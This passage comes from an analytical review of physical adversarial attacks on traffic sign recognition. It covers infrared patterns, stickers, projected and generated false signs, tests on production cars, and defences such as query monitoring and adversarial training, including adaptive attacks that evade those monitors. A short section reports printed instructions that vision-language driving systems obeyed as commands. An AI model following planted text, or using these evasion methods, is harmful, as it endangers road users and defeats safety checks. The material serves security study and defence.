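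The paper's claim of up to 65% fewer queries than earlier work also comes from this digital test. Zimmer and colleagues adapted two existing infrared attacks to traffic signs, and these succeeded 74.6% and 82.6% of the time with 200 queries each. One was designed to be worn by people to hide them from heat-sensing cameras, so it may have worked less well on signs. The physical tests used many more queries, with a budget of 2,500 for each pattern.

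In those tests, the researchers pointed a camera similar to those in driving systems at a real sign from a few metres away, first in a basement and then in a car park. They made ten patterns for each aim. They then mounted the camera in a car and drove toward the sign from 30 metres away. The first two columns of figures show the share of the ten patterns that worked, and the last two show the share of video frames in which a pattern worked.

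| Aim | Indoors, still | Outdoors, still | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

A rate of 100% in the still tests means ten successes out of ten, which is consistent with a true rate as low as about 74%. Nearly all the patterns worked from most of the other indoor camera positions, which were up to 9 metres away, but only half worked from the worst position. Nine of ten patterns worked with a second type of camera.

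The last row covers detectors rather than classifiers, so it is the most relevant to the older dispute. In digital tests, the attack hid signs from YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, and patterns made for one also worked on the other about 93% of the time. In a car moving at 30 km/h, however, the detector still found the sign in about one frame in seven, and a car that needs only a few detections might still register it.

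The attack also depends on dim surroundings, because daylight obscures the infrared pattern. The physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day. In the simulation, the attack made a stop sign read as a speed limit 73.4% of the time at 1,000 lux, but only 15.1% at 4,000 and 1.3% at 5,000. Full daylight is usually above 10,000 lux.

Zimmer and colleagues suggest that an attacker could query a car through a debugging interface or by watching its dashboard. But a dashboard shows at most which sign the car has read, and this attack requires scores. An attacker could more plausibly design the pattern on another model and rely on it transferring to the car's model. In untargeted digital tests with four networks, 56% to 77% of patterns made for one network also fooled another.

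The researchers also built a defence that flags altered signs. It counts the separate shapes an image-segmentation model finds in a picture, since the infrared pattern adds many edges that ordinary signs lack. On photographs from a still camera, the defence reached an F1-score of 99%. This measure combines the share of altered signs it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On pictures from the moving car, the F1-score fell to 85% and the defence missed about a quarter of the attacks. Both F1-scores are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each setting using the same pictures they report results on.

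### The same few models

The physical studies overlap in the systems they test. Feng and colleagues reused a classifier design from Eykholt and colleagues' study, and Zimmer and colleagues tested LISA-CNN again nine years after it first appeared in this research. These networks take small images and are simple by current standards. For this reason, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) recommends testing new attacks on a broader range of models.

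None of the success rates here were measured on a car maker's own software. Zimmer and colleagues used only open models and data, and they reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and two makers of camera sensors. Such attacks have often failed on production cars, whose software does more than classify single frames.

### Printed instructions

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models to describe the scene or choose an action in words. In 2026, researchers misled such systems by placing printed instructions in the camera's view. The model read the words correctly and treated them as a command.

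Printed instructions exploit a different weakness than sign attacks do. The attacker doesn't have to cross a decision boundary, because the model reads the same words a person would. The model's error is following text from a source that has no authority over the car. Better recognition would not fix this, and might make the instructions easier to follow from a distance. A conventional sign classifier isn't exposed to the problem because it can only choose a label from its list.

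## Tests on production cars

A production car gives an attacker less information, and more slowly, than a laboratory model that returns only labels. The dashboard shows either a small icon of a sign or nothing, and each new answer requires another drive past a sign. At one pass per minute, the 5,000 queries that Yuan and colleagues allowed for each image would take about 83 hours.

Most researchers have designed adversarial road signs using other models and then shown them to a car, which tests whether the signs transfer. A few have also adjusted the signs based on how the car responded, which tests how much an attacker can learn by probing the car itself.

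### Early tests

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested signs designed entirely on models other than the car's. They worked for Harman, which supplies electronics to car makers, and wanted to make a car read one speed limit as another. They trained their own classifiers on German speed limit signs and used expectation over transformation to produce about 1,500 altered signs.

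The researchers at first expected fewer than 5% of the altered signs to fool a car, too few to justify printing them all. They therefore showed the signs on a television, photographed the screen from several angles and distances, and tested the photographs on a second classifier with a different design. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. They then chose by hand which of these signs to print.

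The researchers drove a car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert and recorded the output of its sign recognition from the car's internal network. Around 40% of the signs fooled the car, and these did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car read the limit they had chosen or if its sign recognition froze, which it sometimes did for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, although that would have suited an attacker who wanted to hide the sign.

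The researchers designed these signs without feedback from the car. They would have preferred to use a real system in place of the second classifier, but the car read signs only while moving. The 40% figure comes from testing at most a few dozen signs, all of which had passed two rounds of selection, on one unnamed car. It doesn't show how often an unselected sign would have worked.

In *MobilBye* (2019), Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues used no substitute model and learned what they needed from the target's display. The target was the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device that has a camera behind the windscreen and warns the driver but does not control the car. The researchers projected speed limit signs onto a screen, drove toward it at about 25 km/h, and changed one property of the sign at a time.

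The colour of the sign made no difference, but the device ignored signs with any of the seven wrong outlines tested. A projection lasting a tenth of a second was enough to fool the device. It ignored most nonexistent speed limits but read some as real ones, such as 88 as 80 and 180 as 110. In the final demonstration, a drone carrying a projector made the device display a limit of 90 km/h on a city street with a 30 km/h limit.

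These tests show that an attacker can probe a commercial device through its display, but most of the projected signs were not adversarial examples. The device read them as a person would have, but wrongly classified a projection as a real sign.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests that combined the two approaches. Researchers at the security company used their own classifier to design stickers, put them on a 35 mph sign, and showed it to two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras. The stickers worked almost immediately. The researchers then simplified the change step by step while watching the dashboard, until one small strip of black tape was enough to make the car read the sign as 85 mph. Their own classifier had needed several stickers in particular places, so testing on the car revealed a weakness that the classifier did not have.

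The researchers made 125 test runs over four days, and the single strip worked in 25 of the 43 runs that used it, or 58%, according to The Register (2020). In one car, the driver could set the cruise control to the limit the camera read. The car began to accelerate toward 85 mph, and the testers braked before it reached that speed. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera was not fooled, though McAfee describes its testing of that car as very limited.

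### Thirty combinations on four cars

Each of these studies tested one type of recognition system, so none could show how widely an attack would work. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four car models and estimated that their tests covered at least 33.2% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

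The researchers chose three published attacks that try to hide a real sign: RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and SIB and FTE, two later methods designed for detectors. They made each attack for two kinds of sign, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, using the detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as substitutes. That gave six versions of each sign. Not every car recognized both kinds, so there were five pairings of car and sign, and 30 combinations in total.

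The researchers ran each combination three times, at 5 miles (8 kilometres) per hour on sunny afternoons. Two combinations, both on the same car, succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors tested them on research models.

Three runs give little information about any single combination. A sign that worked 60% of the time would fail all three runs in about 6% of such tests. But the small number of runs cannot explain the overall result, because if every combination had worked half the time, only about four of the 30 would have failed all three runs.

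Every combination of sign and car either always worked or never did, so the outcome seems to have depended much more on the match between them than on chance. The signs in the Harman test were similarly consistent. The 90 runs should therefore count as roughly 30 separate results, from only four cars. FTE had also fooled a production car in its inventors' own test, so success on one car model is a poor guide to success on another.

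An attacker who picked a combination at random would succeed 6.67% of the time on average, or one time in fifteen. An attacker who owned the vulnerable model could have tried every version of the sign on it and kept one that worked in all three runs. No version would have worked on the other three models.

The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% exists partly because the two figures count different things. Tests on research models mostly count individual frames or photographs, whereas a sign must stay hidden from a moving car for the whole approach. If the camera had ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack defeated each one 51.6% of the time, the sign would escape detection on only 0.13% of approaches. A low success rate on cars is therefore to be expected even if the signs transferred to cars as well as they did to research models.

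### Cars that remember signs

Most of the cars also had a feature that makes it harder to hide a sign, which Wang, Xie and colleagues call spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, even if the camera no longer detects it. The design is sensible because a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view.

The researchers let each of four cars detect a sign, took the sign out of view, and checked whether the car kept displaying it. Three of the cars did.

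Memory affects hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. To hide a sign from a car that remembers, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack that makes a false sign appear only has to succeed once, because the car then remembers the false sign. If there are *n* independent moments and the attack succeeds with probability *p* at each, the chances of success over the whole approach are

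hiding: *p*ⁿ

appearing: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Over ten independent moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each moment keeps it hidden throughout only 35% of the time. To keep the sign hidden on 90% of approaches, the attack would need a success rate of about 99% at each moment. The infrared attack of Zimmer and colleagues, which hid a sign in 85.7% of frames at 30 km/h, would keep it hidden throughout only 21% of the time. An attack with a 10% chance of making a false sign appear at each moment succeeds at least once 65% of the time.

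Wang, Xie and colleagues concluded that, for cars with this kind of memory, hiding a sign is at least as hard as making a false one appear. They calculated that the success rates could differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. They also found that a success rate that ignores memory could be wrong by about 50 points.

#### How many detections a car needs

This reasoning assumes that a car accepts a sign after a single detection, but a car might wait for several. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on protecting detectors, simulates a car that starts to brake only after it has detected a stop sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive.

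The table shows how much such a rule could matter for the same two attacks as before, one that hides a sign with probability 0.9 at each moment and one that makes a false sign appear with probability 0.1. For simplicity, it assumes the three detections can come at any time during the approach.

| Independent moments | Detections needed | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
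| 10 | 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 10 | 3 | 93% | 7% |
| 100 | 1 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Requiring three detections reverses the appearing attack's advantage when there are few independent frames, but the attack is far ahead under either rule when there are many. Outsiders do not know which rule a production car uses or how many of its frames are independent.

Consecutive real frames show nearly the same view, so they are not independent. A pattern that fools the detector in one frame will usually fool it in the next. If the attack succeeded at every moment or at none, every row of the table would show 90% and 10%, and memory would make no difference. The true figures depend on how much the view changes as the car approaches.

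Memory has a less obvious effect on misreading attacks like Harman's, in which the car detects the sign but records the wrong number. The car may then keep that number in memory. None of these tests shows what a car does when it reads 85 in one frame and 35 in the next.

### Memory does not explain everything

Memory does not seem to be the main reason the hiding attacks failed. If it were, the car without memory should have been the easiest to fool, but none of the attacks worked on it. The only car that any attack fooled was one of the three with memory.

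Four cars are too few to show that memory helps attackers, but the result suggests that something else protected the car without memory, most likely poor transfer from the substitute models. That car's detector may have differed too much from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN for the attacks to work. Alternatively, the signs may have fooled the detector in many frames, but the car briefly detected them in others and reacted, since a car without memory still responds to what it sees at that moment.

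To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the car's detector found in each frame. If it missed the sign in most frames and found it in a few, the attack transferred but could not hide the sign for the whole approach. If it found the sign in nearly every frame, the attack did not transfer. An outsider sees only the final result on the dashboard, so Wang, Xie and colleagues were right to call memory only one potential major factor.

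UC Irvine's public statement about the study (2025) was less cautious. In it, Ningfei Wang said that someone would need only ordinary software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer to defeat the sign recognition in autonomous vehicles. That equipment is enough to make the signs, but 28 of the 30 combinations in the study did not work.

### A false sign that fooled two cars

A year later, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described a much more successful appearing attack. The method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or a logo but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. Someone could place such a picture on a billboard or the back of a vehicle without touching a real sign.

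The researchers designed the pictures using YOLO v5 as the substitute model and did not use any car's outputs to improve them. The printed pictures fooled research detectors in 83.3% of video frames overall.

The researchers then tested two cars from leading brands. One car could not recognize stop signs, so they mainly tested pictures meant to register as a 5 km/h speed limit. They also tried to make a car detect a "children crossing" sign. They placed the pictures ahead of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they moved the car away and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory.

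The researchers report an overall success rate of 97%, but not the number of scenarios or the speed of the cars. With ten runs per scenario, they would need at least 30 runs, 29 of them successful, to get a rate that rounds to 97%. If they tested three pairings of car and sign in both positions, the same rate would mean 58 successes in 60 runs. Either way, the attack was very reliable on these two cars. But repeated runs past the same picture are not independent tests of whether the attack works with other pictures or cars.

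In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. So most people would not mistake it for a sign, but many might find it odd.

#### Why it may have transferred

DiffSign may work on many systems because it imitates broad features they all use. When the researchers removed the text from their generated stop signs, only 19% of people still recognized a stop sign, but a research detector did so in 82% of tests. When they removed the usual shape instead, the detector recognized a stop sign in 62% of tests. Nassi and colleagues similarly found that the Mobileye device depended on a sign's outline.

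In simulated tests, a sign-like outline alone rarely fooled the detector. Pictures made without optimizing them against the detector registered as a stop sign only 0.9% of the time and as a speed limit sign 0.3% of the time. Researchers would still need to show these unoptimized pictures to the cars to find out how easily the cars accept a false sign. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they do not really understand why their optimized pictures transfer so well.

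### How much the type of attack explains

The success rates in the two studies, 6.67% for hiding attacks and 97% for an appearing attack, probably differ partly because of the type of attack. In simulated tests on eight detectors, DiffSign succeeded 82.7% of the time on average. If a car had ten independent chances to detect a sign, an appearing attack with that success rate at each chance would almost always fool it, whether the car needed one detection or three. A hiding attack with the same rate would have to succeed all ten times to keep a sign hidden, which would happen only 15% of the time.

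But other appearing attacks did much worse. Ma and colleagues compared DiffSign with an appearing version of SIB, one of the three methods tried as hiding attacks on the four cars. This version worked 98.6% of the time on the detector used to design it, but only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time on the seven others. An attack that transfers so badly may fail on a production car whether it hides signs or creates them.

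The researchers also put the attacks into a simulated driving system and repeated each test ten times from different starting positions. DiffSign made the car stop every time, while SIB and two versions of an older image-generator attack never did, although all of them were appearing attacks. The older attacks failed mainly because the simulated car recognized their false signs only when it was too close to react in time.

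One brief detection can therefore be enough to put a speed limit on the dashboard but not enough to make a car brake. The tests on real cars covered only the display, so they do not show how often DiffSign would cause an unnecessary stop on a road.

The two studies also used different cars, signs and generations of attack. The two cars were not tested against any of the older appearing attacks, so the 97% could be due to weak recognition in those cars, to an advantage of appearing attacks in general, or to DiffSign in particular. Neither study includes a fair test, which would show hiding and appearing versions of the same method to the same cars at the same speed.

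The two studies are also not fully independent of each other, because Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both. This overlap helps explain why the second study cleared the cars' memory between runs, but it also means that no other group has yet confirmed either result.

### Speed and the driver

The four cars in the NDSS study moved at 5 mph, far below normal road speed. A car at that speed takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign. At 35 mph it takes about two seconds, so the camera records about a seventh as many frames. *AdROD* notes the same effect in its simulations.

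Slow driving gives a car more chances to detect a real sign, which makes hiding attacks harder, so some of the 28 combinations that failed might have worked at normal speed. It also gives an appearing attack more chances to succeed. A faster car has less time to react and more motion blur in its pictures, so higher speed could either improve or reduce safety. Harman's tests at 30 to 70 km/h show that some altered signs work at road speeds, but those signs changed the number a car read rather than hiding the sign.

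A successful attack on recognition may not change how a vehicle drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that prevented more than 70% of detections had no effect on a complete driving system. The system also tracked objects over time and planned its movements, so it could tolerate many missed detections.

False signs can fail in the same way. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes patterns printed on pedestrians' T-shirts, designed to make a detector report stop signs. In several tests the detector often did so, but the vehicle did not stop. The researchers left the reason for future work.

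The production cars offer driver assistance and had a person driving, so a wrong speed limit on the dashboard would have no effect if the driver ignored it. In the McAfee demonstration, the driver had to operate a lever before the cruise control would use the false limit. A test of the displays measures how often the driver receives wrong information, but the risk also depends on how much the driver relies on that information.

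The studies do not fully identify the cars they tested. Wang, Xie and colleagues published a list of five car models but tested only four, adding the fifth so that readers could not identify the vulnerable one. Ma and colleagues hid the brands in their photographs, and Harman did not name its car. This protects drivers while manufacturers work on a fix, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests on the same models or checking whether a software update has changed the outcome.

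### Driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi has no driver to notice a wrong sign, but it may have other sources of information. Fortune (2020) reported that Mobileye, in its reply to the McAfee tests, said autonomous vehicles would supplement sensing with data such as crowd-sourced maps.

A map should help most against attacks that hide signs. If it records a stop sign at a junction, the vehicle can stop even when the camera misses the sign. False signs are harder to handle because real signs can also be missing from the map. Zimmer and colleagues note that map data is often missing or outdated for new roads and construction zones. They also argue that a vehicle that detects a 20 km/h sign will probably brake even if its map gives a limit of 80. A false high limit should be easier to reject, since the vehicle can safely keep to the map's lower limit.

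Other sensors have a similar limitation. Nassi and colleagues suggest that lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could reveal that a projected sign has no physical object behind it, but they add that an attacker could put up a physical sign instead. A printed poster is also a real object, so measuring its shape might not reveal that its picture is deceptive.

These are only arguments about how such vehicles might respond, as no published study appears to have tested adversarial signs on a driverless taxi in service. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver trapped Waymo's driverless taxis with ordinary traffic cones in 2026. The taxis treated the cones as marking a no-go zone, as Waymo had programmed them to do, so the incidents do not show how the taxis would respond to an adversarial sign.

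## Tests of defences against probing

A defender can return less information, hide the gradient, move the decision boundary further from ordinary pictures, or watch for users who send suspicious queries. Researchers have tested all four approaches, mostly on their own models.

### Returning less information

A service can withhold its scores and return only a label. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) measured how many more queries an attacker then needs by running the targeted attack of Ilyas and colleagues with and without scores. On CIFAR-10, the attack took a median of 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with labels alone. On ImageNet, the median was 10,213 with scores, and fewer than half of the label-only attacks finished within 100,000 queries.

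An attacker can avoid much of this extra work by switching to a better label-only method. The table shows the fastest attack of each kind in the same tests. HopSkipJumpAttack was the fastest label-only attack.

| Median queries, targeted attacks | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest attack with scores | 760 | 2,994 | 3,066 |
| Fastest attack with labels only | 957 | 3,968 | 12,625 |

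The two attacks limit the change in different ways, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that withholding scores multiplies the number of queries by 1.3 to 4, far less than the factor of about 230 that Ilyas and colleagues found in 2018.

Rounding the scores is a milder version of the same defence. A service that rounds to one decimal place reports 0.9 for a stop sign whether the true score is 0.90 or 0.87, so the attacker has to make bigger trial changes to see any effect. Rounding does not affect an attacker who uses only the label. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) attacked a commercial nudity detector that returned only a whole number from 1 to 5. They treated 4 and 5 as one label and 1 to 3 as the other, and ran RayS as usual.

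That detector was still harder to fool than their laboratory models. On an ImageNet network, RayS needed a median of 328 queries to bring the change down to 8 brightness steps. On the commercial detector, 225 queries brought it down only to 32 steps, which people would notice. The researchers think this was mainly because the service accepted only ordinary image files, with 256 levels per value, so the attack could not measure small differences in distance.

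### Hiding the gradient

Defensive distillation hides the gradient but did not stop the Boundary Attack or the substitute attack. The researchers who introduced the substitute attack in 2016 tested it on MNIST against three strengths of distillation. They trained an ordinary substitute on the distilled network's labels, then used the substitute's gradient to calculate the change with the fast gradient sign method. The attack succeeded at all three strengths. Distillation flattens the gradient around the training pictures but leaves a boundary nearby, which the substitute can learn to locate.

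They found that adversarial training can have the same weakness if the training examples are too mild. After each batch of ordinary digits, they trained the target on adversarial examples generated from its current weights, with ε set to either 0.15 or 0.3. The table shows how often the trained networks misclassified new adversarial examples.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Examples made on the target | Examples made on a substitute |
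|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With training at 0.15, the attacker did better without access to the target than with it, which is a sign of a misleading gradient, since full access should never make an attack less successful. With training at 0.3, the substitute attack almost stopped working at the same strength, and at 0.4 it succeeded about a tenth of the time. All of these attacks took a single step, so the figure of 1.31% is weak evidence of how stronger attacks would do.

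### Adversarial training today

Researchers now usually test adversarially trained models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that has full access to the model. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four strong ImageNet models on 1,000 pictures, with changes of up to 4 brightness steps. The best model's accuracy fell from 79.7% on the original pictures to 62.3% under attack, so the attack fooled it on about 22% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The weakest model's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 42.2%, a loss of about 41% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

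A black-box attacker should usually do worse than AutoAttack. But 4 steps is a tight limit, since many of the query attacks in earlier sections allowed about 13 and many of the transfer attacks allowed 16.

Adversarial training also makes a model worse at classifying ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this for 186 adversarially trained models, comparing almost all of them with a normally trained model of the same or a similar design. The table shows averages for the three groups tested with L-infinity limits.

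| Pictures | Limit | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet models were 17.9 points below the best ordinary model, but about half of that gap comes from differences in design. The CIFAR-100 figure is less certain because most of its comparisons used similar rather than identical designs. With identical designs only, the loss was 14.0 points. The best models do better than these averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under attack.

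These tests also leave out pictures that differ from any original by more than the limit. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust models labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". The search used only the models' probabilities, so someone with score access to a service could run it too.

Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a selection of the pictures. Each model agreed with them about half of the time, but the two models' rates had to average 50%, because exactly one of them could match each choice. The results for 17 other robust models, which played no part in making the pictures, are more informative. These models matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. A model can therefore resist small changes and still classify pictures differently from people.

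### Watching for an attack in progress

A boundary search sends many nearly identical pictures, which most users have no reason to do. Query monitoring looks for this pattern. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a system that works in four steps:

1. Turn each query into a fingerprint of 256 numbers, using a network trained to give similar pictures similar numbers.
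2. Store the fingerprints of each user's recent queries.
3. For each new query, find the 50 most similar fingerprints from the same user and calculate their average distance from the new one.
4. If the average is below a threshold, close the account.

At the chosen threshold, 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would raise an alarm if someone sent them all in random order. The Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 alarms per picture, so an attacker would have used up 288 accounts on each one. That is one alarm every 51 queries, the fastest possible rate for a system that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

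Storage was cheap. Google's service allowed one user at most 10.8 million queries in 100 hours, and their fingerprints would take up 5.5 GB.

The attack still succeeded every time, so this defence works only if new accounts are expensive. Blacklight, the system that Li and colleagues built, instead compares each query with those of all users and refuses the suspicious ones:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50, so that most small changes disappear.
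2. Take every run of 20 neighboring values, or 50 for large pictures, and scramble it into a single number called a hash. The calculation includes a secret random value, so an attacker cannot predict the result.
3. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint.
4. Refuse the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one earlier query.

A 32-by-32 colour picture has 3,053 such runs, and each pixel value is in at most 20 of them, so changing one value replaces an average of at most a third of a hash out of the 50. Two versions of the same picture usually have nearly the same fingerprint, while the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures have almost nothing in common.

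Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It detected every attack, after an average of 19 to 48 queries for the Boundary Attack and 2 to 7 for the other four. On traffic signs, it caught 64% of the Boundary Attack's queries and at least 98% of the queries from each of the others. When Blacklight refused the queries it caught, no attack succeeded on any task within 100,000 queries. Its fingerprints for a million queries take up about 2 GB.

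On CIFAR-10, the 2019 system caught fewer than 2% of attack queries, and attackers who carried on after each alarm succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The share is low because the system resets after each alarm, so it can catch at most one query in 51. Chen and colleagues designed it to make attacks expensive rather than to stop them, which was Li and colleagues' goal.

#### False alarms

Blacklight raised false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures, but these came from standard collections, in which few pictures resemble one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) also tested ordinary pictures that look alike, such as stills from a surveillance camera. The tests used 100 sequences of 50 queries for each kind of picture. The table shows how many sequences raised an alarm with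 the settings for ImageNet.

| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, retuned | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Retuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but made it miss more than half of the attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) had already studied this trade-off mathematically and derived upper limits on the detection rates of a general class of monitors.

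Once the new method has found at least 15 similar queries, it also checks how the model's score for the original class changed over time. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the score tends to drift. For the camera stills, the score moved up and down without a trend.

Lee and colleagues also hid the first 50 queries of attacks among 7,000 ordinary pictures, including 2,000 camera stills. With the ImageNet settings, an average of 6% of the queries the new method flagged were innocent, compared with 42% for Blacklight. The new method needed at most about 25 MB of memory, but it keeps only recent sequences, and each test had only about 30,000 queries. Blacklight's fingerprints for that many queries would take about 50 MB, so the saving is modest.

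#### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who knew about the earlier monitors got past them. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested six attacks modified to avoid detection. Against Blacklight, the attacks succeeded on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 37% to 93% of ImageNet pictures. Against the 2019 system, they succeeded on 53% to 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

Lee and colleagues ran two of the same modified attacks against Blacklight. On ImageNet, the attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of 20 pictures. On CIFAR-10, neither succeeded within 50,000 queries, although both had succeeded every time in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different target models and may have set up the attacks differently. Both studies clearly show a weakness in Blacklight, but neither reliably estimates how often an attacker would succeed.

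Wang and colleagues report that these attacks had a 0% success rate against their monitor, and Lee and colleagues report the same for theirs. Those results deserve caution, because Li and colleagues had also tested adapted attacks on Blacklight and concluded that it was highly robust. The main performance measures in *AdvQDet* also leave out false alarms, which were Blacklight's other weakness. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both weaknesses to comparing each new query with one earlier query at a time.

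A monitor cannot detect an attack that sends no queries, so Chen and colleagues suggested combining their monitor with ensemble adversarial training, in which the target learns from adversarial examples made on several other models. On CIFAR-10, this training cut the success rate of a one-step transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%. The trained model misclassified 14.6% of unaltered pictures, so the attack added almost nothing to its ordinary errors. But the training had raised that error rate from 7.8%. Newer transfer attacks are also much stronger than the ones in this 2019 test.

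### When some queries cost more than others

Most studies count every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for a service that looks for forbidden pictures. Someone who uploads a harmless photograph to a social network attracts no attention, but an upload that the classifier flags as forbidden can get the account suspended. They propose the measure

cost = *Q*(total) × *c*₀ + *Q*(flagged) × *c*(flagged)

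where *Q*(total) is the number of all queries, *Q*(flagged) is the number that the classifier labels as forbidden, *c*₀ is the basic cost of a query, and *c*(flagged) is the extra cost of a flagged one.

An attacker who starts with a forbidden picture and searches near the boundary will often send queries that the classifier labels as forbidden. In tests of five label-only attacks on an ImageNet model, with the original class treated as "forbidden", between 50% and 84% of queries would have been flagged. Modified versions of the attacks were then designed to send fewer flagged queries in exchange for more harmless ones.

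On the commercial nudity detector, RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The new version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. RayS is more efficient if flags are ignored, but if each flag counts as 1,000 extra queries, the totals are 172,225 for RayS and 79,311 for the new version. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flag should count as between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations, so an attacker who didn't want to wait would need about 25 accounts for RayS and 12 for the new version.

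Attacks designed to reduce the number of flagged queries can still be noticed. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Reducing flagged queries can also increase the total number of queries. For attacks that minimize L2 distance, the versions with the fewest flagged queries sent 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea to other relative weights for flagged and unflagged queries, with attacks that minimize the weighted total instead of only the number of flagged queries.

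### What a car maker can use

Query monitoring works only if the defender can see the queries. Someone who wants to fool a car can buy one, or only its camera unit, and test signs on it without the manufacturer seeing the queries or having an account to close. The defender also can't rely on some queries carrying a higher penalty than others, because no sign is forbidden. If an altered stop sign still registers as a stop sign, the attacker loses only the time it takes to drive past again.

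A monitor inside the car would receive every frame, but the frames of an ordinary drive look alike. Blacklight raised an alarm on nearly every set of camera stills and would probably do the same on a road. The second check that Lee and colleagues added might not solve this, because their method treats a steadily rising score as evidence of an attack, and the score for a real sign will often rise steadily as a car approaches it. Their stills came from surveillance cameras, so they did not test this. A car also can't simply refuse a suspicious frame, because it still has to react to the road.

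Car makers already reveal very little through the dashboard. They could also restrict access to the internal network, from which Morgulis and colleagues read their test car's results. That would make such tests harder to automate, though an attacker could still point a camera at the dashboard. It would not prevent attacks that use signs designed entirely on other models.

Adversarial training can work in a car because it changes the model and doesn't depend on knowing who made the picture. But its benefits were measured on changes of 4 or 8 brightness steps, while a sticker or a strip of tape can turn white to black. The accuracy lost on unaltered pictures also varies so much between sets of pictures that a manufacturer would have to measure it on its own pictures of signs. A car that misses more signs in ordinary driving could be more dangerous than one that a rare attacker can fool.

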